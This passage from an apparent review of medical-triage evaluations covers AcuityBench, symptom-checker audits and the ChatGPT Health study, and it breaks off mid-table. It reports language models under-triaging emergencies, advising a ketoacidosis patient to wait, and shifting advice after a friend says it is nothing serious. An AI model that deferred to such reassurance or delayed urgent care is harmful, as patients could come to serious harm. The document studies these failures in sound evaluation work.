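Ilicki and colleagues faced this gap between outcome and judgment when choosing their cases. All the cases came from reports of real or potential harm, but they left out extremely atypical ones because they wanted preventable events. That is reasonable in a test of whether advice was sensible, but it also removes patients who were harmed despite sensible advice, and the harm to those patients is part of the harm from waiting.

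Most researchers also drop cases that have no clear answer. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, began with 228 questions about breathing problems. They excluded 12 that lacked clinical information and 10 for which they couldn't settle on a stable reference answer. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded 76 conversations, most of them for being too vague, including one that said only that an infant had been crying for two hours. Parents send messages like that in real life, and the best reply is usually a follow-up question.

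Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) keep such cases in *CARE-Bench* and count a request for more information as the correct answer. They used GPT-5.5 to rebuild 500 cases from published consultations and revealed each case in up to three stages. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the cases, so the benchmark's answers have less clinical authority than those of a panel of specialists. When the right move was to ask, models told to be brief, safe and action-oriented asked only 33.5% of the time.

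### How AcuityBench handles disagreement

AcuityBench keeps many of the cases that physicians disagree about and scores them separately. Its 914 cases come from five public sources: HealthBench, a collection of test conversations between users and a chatbot; posts from r/AskDocs; the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues used to test ChatGPT Health; a set of synthetic messages to clinics; and the 2015 vignettes.

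| Source | Cases | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations | 369 | 61 |
| r/AskDocs posts | 362 | 133 |
| ChatGPT Health vignettes | 78 | 0 |
| Synthetic clinic messages | 60 | 18 |
| 2015 vignettes | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 914 | 217 |

Linzmayer and colleagues kept the original labels for 247 of the cases, including all the ChatGPT Health vignettes, because those labels already fitted the four-level scale. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, five working independently on each case. They could choose a level from A to D, or a boundary such as C|D if two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. The middle rating became the reference answer.

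The researchers sorted cases into consensus and ambiguous groups by comparing all ten pairs of the five physicians' ratings. The distance between two ratings is the square of the number of levels between them, and a rating on the boundary between two levels counts as agreeing with both. A case is ambiguous if the average distance is above 0.75. If four physicians choose C and one chooses A, four pairs are two levels apart, so the average is 4 × 4/10 = 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. If three choose C and two choose D, six pairs are one level apart, so the average is 0.6 and the case goes into the consensus group with C as the correct answer. A model that answers D is then marked wrong for over-triage, even though two of the five physicians also chose D.

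This rule classed 450 of the 667 rated cases as consensus and the other 217 as ambiguous. Adding the 247 cases with existing labels brought the consensus group to 697. Linzmayer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.863 for the 450 consensus cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones, but a gap was inevitable because the researchers had used disagreement to separate the groups. For all 667 rated cases, alpha was 0.545, which means the physicians disagreed a little under half as much as expected by chance. This is the better estimate of how much emergency physicians agree on written cases like these.

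### Results for twelve models

The main scores use the 527 consensus cases with a single correct level. In April 2026, the researchers ran 12 models five times on each case and took the most common answer. They did this in both formats, letters and free conversation, with GPT-4.1 judging which level each free reply conveyed. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Letter: exact | Letter: over | Letter: under | Free: exact | Free: over | Free: under |
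|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

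All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in free conversation than when they answered with a letter. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate with letters, but its under-triage rose from 7% to 26% in conversation. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats, but in conversation its under-triage doubled and its over-triage fell by two-thirds. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational answer was less urgent 91% of the time on average. This shift made the models more accurate on levels A and B and less accurate on C and D.

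Errors by GPT-4.1 could have produced this shift. To check, two of the researchers labelled 132 replies. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 75% and 84% of the replies they could label, and with each other on 73%. GPT-4.1 didn't consistently pick a lower level than they did, so its errors probably didn't cause the shift. The check didn't test how a worried patient would have understood the same replies.

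The rates also depend on the mix of cases. Half of the 527 are emergencies, which a model can't over-triage because there is no higher level. Among the cases where over-triage was possible, Claude Opus 4.7's rate with letters was about 15%, compared with 7.7% across all cases. When Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels equal weight, every model's accuracy fell. When they left out the Reddit posts, GPT-5-mini dropped from third place to eighth, although the top and bottom models kept their places.

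### Do models share physicians' uncertainty?

For the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of a model's five answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels by which the model's answers would have to move to match the physicians' ratings. If one physician chooses B, three choose C and one chooses D, while the model answers C all five times, two answers would have to move by one level, so the distance is 0.4. The 12 models had average distances of 0.82 to 0.96.

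Some distance between the models' answers and the physicians' ratings is unavoidable, since two panels of five physicians would also differ by chance. But the models' answers varied much less than the physicians' ratings. When the researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half fell on a single urgency level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. The physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in 8%. The pooled answers were also more urgent than the physicians' ratings, by about a third of a level on average.

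A narrow spread doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, because a model's spread comes from randomness in how it generates text, while the physicians' spread comes from differences between people. A single physician who rated the same case five times might also be quite consistent. Still, the comparison shows that asking a model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

The researchers also replaced one physician at a time with a model. This changed the panel's middle rating in 32% to 39% of substitutions, depending on the model. Replacing one physician with another would presumably sometimes change it too.

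Finally, they gave GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An outside emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every one, but agreed with the model's chosen level in only 10 and with the panel's middle rating in only 6. In one case, a person had walked through a doorway near a bat. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 both based their choice on whether the bat could have touched the person, but the reviewer accepted more risk and chose home monitoring, while GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department.

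False ratings could also mislead GPT-5.4 about how uncertain a case was. The researchers attached invented, conflicting ratings to 20 emergencies on which all five physicians had agreed. The model still chose the emergency department in 14 of them, but it moved five down to C and one further down to home monitoring.

### Scores, and how they mislead

Exact match, the share of cases in which the model gives the reference level, counts a small error the same as a large one.

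Weighted kappa, like alpha, compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce, and larger errors count for more. But it doesn't distinguish between recommending care that is too urgent and care that is not urgent enough. In a test with 25 cases at each of the four levels, suppose one model sends ten of the 25 emergencies to a clinic within 48 hours, missing 40% of them, and gets every other case right. Another sends ten level C patients to the emergency department and gets every other case right. Both have an exact match of 90%, and if each error counts in proportion to its size in levels, both have a weighted kappa of about 0.92.

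ChatGPT-5.5 happened to have the same kappa in Xiao and colleagues' respiratory test, which had 50 questions at each of three risk levels.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 13.3% | 22% |

Grok 4.1 under-triaged more than one in five of the questions that called for emergency care, even though its kappa was above 0.8, which is usually considered very good agreement. The overall under-triage rate is lower partly because it includes questions about problems that a patient can manage at home, which no model can under-triage. The percentages for high-risk questions matter most for safety, but their exact values are uncertain because there were only 50 such questions (ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four questions).

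Xiao and colleagues reported the direction and size of errors separately. They called an error severe if the advice was at least two levels too low, or if it delayed care for a patient who needed emergency assessment. They also accepted a range of answers where more than one was reasonable, so a model is not penalised for agreeing with a minority of sensible physicians.

Counting only missed emergencies can mislead in the opposite way. In the urology test, 25 of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. As Cai and colleagues point out, a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would be right half the time and never miss an emergency. The six models caught between 93% and 100% of the emergencies, so none beat that rule on sensitivity. They were far more useful than the rule because they rarely sent the other patients to the emergency department. They were weaker at distinguishing patients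 who needed a clinic from those who could stay at home, and recognised between 52% and 88% of the home cases, depending on the model.

Scores also depend on how researchers combine repeated answers. Cai and colleagues ran each vignette three times. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right advice in 93% of its replies to emergencies, but for 3 of the 25 emergencies, at least one of its three replies recommended less than emergency care. AcuityBench scores the most common of five answers, so a model that sent an emergency patient to a clinic in two runs out of five could still get full marks for that case, even though a patient normally sees only one reply.

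A safety score can also hide errors by counting near misses as successes. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic cases of fever, modelled on visits to Nigerian primary health centres. Clinical guidelines determined whether the right answer was to treat the patient at the centre, refer them the same day or refer them immediately. Under a lenient measure from an earlier version of the test, a model passed an emergency as long as it didn't choose treatment at the centre, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 100%. Under a strict measure that required immediate referral, it scored 23%, because it had chosen same-day referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies. Those 77 included patients with meningitis and sepsis, for whom a delay of several hours could be fatal.

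A cost-weighted score deals with both direction and size by giving each kind of error its own penalty. Gabriel and Olawuyi propose these:

| Right answer | Model: treat here | Model: refer today | Model: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B delayed 77 emergencies, which at 8 penalty points each gives 616 points. Its other errors add about 150, bringing the average to 3.8 points per patient. Referring everyone immediately would give 60 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 240 points, or 1.2 per patient, so by this measure the model is worse than no triage.

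The penalties can also change which model looks best. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 68% against 63%. But Claude made fewer under-triage errors, so its average penalty was lower, at 0.7 to 0.9 points against 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama. (Gabriel and Olawuyi report higher totals that put Llama slightly ahead, but those totals can't be derived from their published penalties and error counts.) Llama would have the lower average if the penalty for referring a patient who could have been treated at the centre were more than about 5 points, instead of 1 to 3. A health system with overcrowded hospitals could reasonably choose such a penalty.

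Even these penalties are a crude measure of the harm caused by waiting. A model loses 8 points for every emergency it refers the same day instead of immediately, however fast the illness progresses and however long the delay lasts. A more accurate score would need a separate penalty for each case, based on how much the delay would harm that patient.

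## Comparing with symptom checkers and with people deciding alone

A penalty score can show which of two models is safer, but whether a patient should use either depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. A model that missed 15% of emergencies could help someone who would miss 25% alone, but it would endanger someone who would otherwise have phoned a nurse who misses 5%. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, point out that most studies leave out this comparison and treat the software as if it made the decision alone. The alternatives with the most evidence are people's own judgment and symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and suggest a cause, a level of care or both.

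### How a symptom checker reaches its advice

Many symptom checkers follow fixed rules. The user picks a main complaint, such as chest pain, and answers preset questions about it. Each answer leads to another question or to advice, so the same answers always produce the same result. Some developers, including the makers of the Swedish checker, take their rules from established triage guidelines.

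Other checkers calculate probabilities, for example with a Bayesian network, which stores how likely each symptom is under each disease. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 users with chest pain are having a heart attack. Half of those 20 are sweating, and so are 10% of the other 980, or 98 users. Sweating therefore raises the probability of a heart attack from 2% to about 9% (10 of 108). If the pain spreads to the arm in 60% of heart attacks and 15% of other cases, a user who reports both symptoms has a 29% probability, assuming the symptoms are unrelated within each group. The checker then needs a rule for turning the probability into advice, such as sending people to hospital when it is above a break-even value.

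A language model has no set list of questions or explicit threshold, and generates its advice as text from patterns learned in training. It can therefore respond to details that no developer wrote a question for, but its advice can change from one run to the next, and nobody can look up the rule behind it. The difference may shrink as developers build language models into symptom checkers. So far, most evidence from real use concerns the older symptom checkers. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four eligible studies, all of rule-based tools.

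### The 2015 audit

The 45 vignettes from 2015 come from the first large audit of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which tested 23 free checkers in English. Fifteen vignettes described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung. Another 15 described conditions that needed a doctor but not an emergency department, such as an ear infection, and 15 described conditions suitable for self-care, such as a cold.

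The symptom checkers gave the right triage advice in 57% of 532 tests, including 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-emergencies and 33% of the self-care cases. Individual checkers scored between 33% and 78%. The checker iTriage always recommended emergency care, which is the right answer for a third of these vignettes.

According to Medical Xpress (2015), the symptom checkers were roughly as accurate as the telephone triage lines that primary care practices used, and better than a general internet search.

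### Whether the checkers improved

Five years later, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues tested 22 checkers on the same 45 vignettes in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022). Median accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. The table shows the share of correct answers from checkers that could recommend all three levels of care, so its 2015 figures differ from those above. The last column is from an earlier survey in which 91 laypeople judged the same vignettes without help.

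| Correct level | 11 checkers, 2015 | 17 checkers, 2020 | 91 laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 79% | 57% | 68% |
| Non-emergency | 58% | 72% | 68% |
| Self-care | 46% | 46% | 47% |

In 2015, the checkers' caution came with over-triage, which was 2.8 times as common as under-triage. They recommended emergency care for 32% of the non-emergencies and 18% of the self-care cases. By 2020, these shares had fallen to 13% and 3%, but the share of emergencies they missed had risen from 21% to 43%.

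Across all the checkers, the median sensitivity for emergencies fell from 85.7% to 51.9%, and the median false-alarm rate fell from 17.9% to 6.7%. Among 1,000 users of whom 50 had an emergency, this would mean about 17 more missed emergencies and 106 fewer needless referrals. The change would do more harm than good if a missed emergency is more than about six times as bad as a needless referral.

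Some of the change may come from differences in which checkers were audited and how their advice was scored. Only eight checkers were in both audits, and five of those became more accurate overall. When a checker gave different advice for each possible diagnosis, Semigran and colleagues counted the most urgent advice, while Schmieding and colleagues counted the advice for the first diagnosis listed. But this difference affected only three checkers, and a separate Australian audit from 2020 also found low sensitivity, with a median of 61.5%.

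The checkers got somewhat better at diagnosis but not at triage. In both audits, when a checker listed the right diagnosis first, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time. Some developers may have assigned the wrong level of urgency to a disease, or one that suits another country's health system.

Systematic reviews also describe large differences between checkers. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence about safety, and *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described the variation itself as a hazard. In the 2025 review of 19 studies, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel found accuracies from 11.5% to 90%. The 90% was for Doctorlink, which only one study in the review had tested. That study, *Accuracy of online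 symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021), audited ten checkers.

The accuracy of the symptom checker Symptomate ranged from 11.5% to 77.8% across studies, which used different cases and from two to six levels of urgency. A checker's published accuracy figure is therefore nearly meaningless without the details of the test.

### People deciding alone

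In the review, laypeople's average accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4% across four studies, the largest with 5,000 participants. People were better at recognising emergencies (67.9% on average) than cases they could manage at home (35.6%).

On the 2015 vignettes, the median layperson recognized 73.3% of the emergencies and mistook 10% of the other cases for emergencies. Four of the 22 checkers from 2020 (Ada, Healthwise, Isabel and Mayo) recognized more emergencies and raised fewer false alarms. Five others, including the British NHS checker and Drugs.com, beat the median layperson at deciding whether someone needed professional care at all. No checker beat the median layperson on both decisions, so the best checker would depend on which question the user had.

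Most of these laypeople were judging a stranger's symptoms from a written description. Someone in pain at night knows more about how they feel but may be frightened or reluctant to go out, so their decision could be better or worse than the survey results suggest.

### Language models on everyday complaints

The most direct comparison of all three uses the 45 Reddit posts that Kopka and colleagues selected to match what people enter into symptom checkers. In late 2023 and early 2024, they collected answers from 198 laypeople (20 posts each), 12 symptom checkers and five language models, including GPT-4. Consistent with the earlier finding, the software was more accurate on these posts than on the 2015 vignettes, but laypeople's overall accuracy was about the same on both (62.4% and 60.9%).

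*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) later tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on the same posts, running each post ten times. The bottom row of the table shows the result of advising everyone to see a doctor and no one to go to an emergency department.

| | All 45 posts | 2 emergencies | 30 non-emergencies | 13 self-care cases |
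|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 62.4% | 78.6% | 73.2% | 34.6% |
| Symptom checkers | 67.8% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 46.8% |
| Language models, 2023 | 67.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% |
| ChatGPT models, 2025–26 | 63.3% | 100% | 82.5% | 13.4% |
| Always "see a doctor" | 66.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rule scores about as well as the software because two-thirds of the posts call for a non-emergency appointment. The 2023 language models came close to following it. Their overall accuracy was higher than laypeople's, but they were much worse at telling people when they could stay at home, the decision laypeople found hardest. The symptom checkers were better at this than both the models and laypeople, although the researchers counted a checker's answer as correct if at least one of the two students entering the cases got the right advice.

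Newer models weren't consistently better. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Thinking each got 70.7% right, while GPT-5.2 Thinking got 52.0%. A model that got every self-care case wrong and every other case right would score 71%, so GPT-5.2 Thinking must also have misjudged many of the non-emergency cases. It probably sent most of those to emergency care, since 88% of errors across all the models were over-triage.

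Some of this caution depends on the instructions. When Kopka and Feufel told the models to compare the case with typical ones and mentally test their advice before answering, accuracy on self-care cases rose from 13.4% to 29.8%. GPT-4.1, which had never recommended self-care with the standard prompt, now recommended it in 43.8% of the cases where it was the right advice. Recognition of emergencies fell slightly, from 100% of runs to 98%. The models could evidently identify more of the milder cases than their answers to the standard prompt showed.

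### Objections to the audits

The 2015 vignettes and their answers have been public for over a decade, so developers could have tuned symptom checkers to them and language models could have learned them in training. Results from Linzmayer and colleagues suggest that language models memorised the answers only partly, if at all. They tested 12 models on 34 of these vignettes, 30 of which kept their original answer. A model that had memorised the original answers could therefore have scored at least 88%, but the average was 59.6% and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 76.5%. The Reddit posts were also public, so Kopka and colleagues recommend continually drawing new cases without published answers.

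Some of the original answers are also doubtful. When emergency physicians rated the 15 non-emergency vignettes for AcuityBench, they disagreed widely about five and placed six on the boundary between two levels. They judged two to be clear emergencies, so a checker that recommended emergency care for those two would have lost marks in 2015 for advice the later panel supported. Thirteen of the 45 vignettes also mentioned where the patient had gone for care, which can reveal the answer. Linzmayer and colleagues removed those clues.

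A realistic mix of cases creates a different problem because it contains few emergencies. If there are only two, a model that misses a third of all emergencies still has a 44% chance of getting both right, so the ChatGPT models' perfect score is weak evidence of safety. Running the same two posts ten times adds little evidence. If emergencies stayed this rare, researchers would need 1,125 posts to get 50 of them. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026), which used Japanese vignettes, found that a model repeatedly under-triaged cases with warning signs, even at settings that made its answers more consistent. It makes sense to use one set of cases to estimate everyday accuracy and another, with many emergencies, to measure how often a model misses them.

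The person entering the case can also change the result. Symptom checkers often ask about things that a vignette doesn't mention, so that person has to guess or skip the question. Schmieding and colleagues had one research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, enter the cases, and consider this their study's greatest limitation. In the Reddit test, two students entered every post. The checkers leaned more towards over-triage than they had on the 2015 vignettes with one student's entries, and less with the other's. Researchers can avoid this problem in tests of language models by pasting the same text into each one, but patients will still describe the same illness in different ways.

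Kopka and Feufel propose a better procedure in a separate paper, *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026). Researchers would sample real cases in realistic proportions, have two panels of physicians agree on the answers, and ask at least two people to enter each case, choosing "not sure" when information is missing. Tools that did well would go on to tests with users and then to clinical trials. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, consider vignettes insufficient, however well chosen. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home and the care they use. Such studies would include people who wrongly stay at home, but would take far longer. Schmieding and colleagues defend vignettes as a quick first check that researchers can repeat whenever a product changes.

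The three-level scale is another weakness for judging the cost of waiting. Kopka and Feufel's instructions to ChatGPT described non-emergency care as seeing a doctor, for example, in the next week. Their proposed procedure for making studies comparable also counts patients who need care within a day as non-emergencies, so telling a patient who needs a doctor tomorrow to go next week counts as correct. The procedure does recommend repeating the analysis with finer levels. The 2025 review includes a few studies with a separate level for urgent care. Symptom checkers got 53.3% of those cases right on average and laypeople 50%, while the only figure for a language model, from before 2025, was 16.7%.

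## Choosing how the model must answer: the dispute over ChatGPT Health

A patient who asks a chatbot about a wheeze usually gets several paragraphs of advice, sometimes with a question at the end. Many tests of urgency instead ask for a simpler answer, such as one letter from A to D, because it is easy to score. Researchers call this forced choice. A public dispute over whether it gives a fair picture of a model began in February 2026, when Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

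### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the prompt included a remark from a friend or relative, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. They entered all 960 prompts on the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch.

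The prompt told the service to use only the information in the message. It had to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter, and a confidence from 0 to 100%. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

Three physicians separately chose the correct levels, using published guidelines, and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.90). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, calls the physicians independent, but all three were authors of the study. They gave half of the vignettes a single correct level and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

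| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The service did best in the middle of the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it favours the middle because extreme cases are rare in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the service missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke, which are as extreme as cases get.

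Most of the over-triage at level A was mild. The service usually recommended a routine appointment, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department, although Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported that it sent 64% of them there. When the vignette left out test results, 95.3% of the answers at level A were too urgent, compared with 34.4% when it included them. For a patient with a viral sore throat, all 16 answers recommended staying at home when the vignette mentioned a negative strep test. When it didn't, 13 of the 16 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and some gave the need for a strep test as the reason. The reference answer was A in both versions, so recommending a visit for a reasonable test counted as an error.

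### Naming the danger and advising a wait

Adding test results didn't improve the service's advice in the two emergencies. One patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is very thirsty and slightly nauseated. Given only the symptoms, the service recommended the emergency department every time. When the vignette also included blood results that meet the criteria for ketoacidosis, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 16 answers. Some of these answers named ketoacidosis and warned that it could get worse, but described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as reassuring.

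The asthma replies were similar. In the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the service replied that there was no immediate threat to life, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and to breathe without using the neck muscles. Neither observation shows how the attack will develop over the next few hours. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers told the journal's reviewers that the service seemed to be waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the failures came in scenarios with an "element of time", where the service often misjudged how long the patient could wait.

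The letter may also have matched the advice poorly. Several of these replies recommended "prompt" care or care "soon", but the scale has no level between going now and going within 24 to 48 hours. A model recommending care that afternoon would have to choose one of those two levels.

The researchers also tested a banner, separate from the triage letter, that links users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about such patients. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone and in none of the 16 that included normal laboratory results. For another patient, it appeared more often when the results were included, so normal results can't explain its absence in general.

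### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four vignettes about an asthma patient and a ketoacidosis patient, each with and without test results. The under-triage rate was 87.5% for the asthma vignettes (28 of 32 answers) and 15.6% for the ketoacidosis vignettes (5 of 32). Including the 128 answers about textbook emergencies lowers the overall rate to 17% (33 of 192). The researchers added those answers on 27 January in response to a reviewer, and OpenAI may have updated the service by then.

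The 16 variants of each vignette provide less evidence than 16 different vignettes would. As the same reviewer pointed out, changing details such as race and sex rarely changed the answer, so the service didn't really face 960 separate tests. The 64 answers give a fairly good estimate of how it handled two particular patients in January, but they are weak evidence of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

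The rate also depends on what counts as an emergency. For another 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a suspected blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of its answers to these scenarios, and those answers counted as correct. If the physicians had accepted only D for a few more scenarios, the reported under-triage rate could have been higher and would have covered more illnesses.

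### Remarks from friends and relatives

Some variants included a remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the service's answer differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 cases without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

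The proportion of changed answers rose fourfold after such a remark, from 8 of 240 to 32 of 240, although Futurism described the service as almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms. The odds of a changed answer (changed answers divided by unchanged ones) rose from 8/232 to 32/208, a ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each vignette, which gives a larger figure when a few vignettes account for most of the changes.

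The answers also changed in both directions, with only 21 of the 40 changes towards less urgent care. Some of the remarks were falsely alarming. Of the 32 changes in answers with a remark, 30 stayed within the levels that the physicians accepted. In cases with a single correct level of C or higher, the service under-triaged in 13.4% of answers with a remark and 17.9% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

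Such remarks may influence other models more. In a later experiment that used the original prompts for the two emergency patients, without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every variant. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the ketoacidosis patient in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark. For the asthma patient, it recommended emergency care in five of eight variants without a remark and two of eight with one. These numbers are small, but the ketoacidosis result is hard to attribute to chance, and D was the only correct answer for that patient.

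### The case for the test and OpenAI's reply

The strongest case for the test holds whatever the exact percentage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician, the service accepted questions about emergencies, and no clinician checked its answers before patients saw them. The format allowed it to choose D, since it did so for every textbook emergency. Yet when given laboratory results that established ketoacidosis, it sometimes named the condition and still recommended waiting. One such reply could lead to a patient's death, and a service with millions of users would send many replies.

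Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the vignettes were easier than real messages, because they were complete and well organised. Real users leave things out, so the service would be unlikely to do better with them. This is plausible, but real users can answer questions, and the prompt didn't allow the service to ask any.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. Nadkarni replied that people would use it for triage whatever its intended purpose.

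One of the journal's reviewers had raised a similar concern before publication and suggested letting the service answer freely, then sorting its replies into the four levels. The researchers kept the fixed format because it made scoring consistent, and acknowledged in the paper that it might exclude advice that was more hedged. They reported that they hadn't tried any other wording of the prompt, so their test couldn't show how much the format mattered.

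### Repeating the test in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that test this. The March version reported only the first, under a title that attributed triage failure to "evaluation format, not model capability". The October version adds the second, and its conclusion is narrower.

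For the first experiment, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered them in the exam-style format and as ordinary messages from patients, with no restrictions on the reply. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages. For one asthma case, the researchers also kept the text the same and changed only the form of the answer, running each model 25 times in each format:

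| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The first three models always recommended emergency care when they could use their own words, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain their low scores. Requiring a letter answer also wasn't enough by itself to cause the failure. All five models chose the right letter in all five runs when the researchers cut the case down to a very short message from the patient and slightly changed the background instructions.

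In March, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores a model's performance, but they now say that this claim is not supported in general. Their comparison of exam prompts with ordinary messages changed several things at once, and the new scenarios weren't equivalent to the old ones. For example, the ketoacidosis patient in the new scenario had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which made the emergency much more obvious than in the original.

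The second experiment tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and other variations. A language model rewrote each vignette in a patient's style, and a physician checked the rewrites. The researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Each model answered both versions with a letter and in free text. In separate runs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged the level of every free-text reply.

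| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text in the patient's style was now about three percentage points less accurate than the original prompt, whereas in the first experiment it was more accurate. With the original wording, free text barely changed overall accuracy. These differences are small, and they are less certain than the published p-values imply because the statistical tests treated answers about closely related vignettes as independent.

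The format mattered much more for emergencies. Models under-triaged 17% of them with the original prompt, 50% in free text, and 21% when the same patient-style message ended with a request for one letter. This agrees with AcuityBench, in which all 12 models' responses seemed less urgent in free conversation. The asthma result in the first experiment was the opposite, so neither format is safer in every case.

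The emergency figures again come from only four vignettes. This table shows how many answers for each vignette were below D, and gives both counts where the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's style, letter | Six models, patient's style, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
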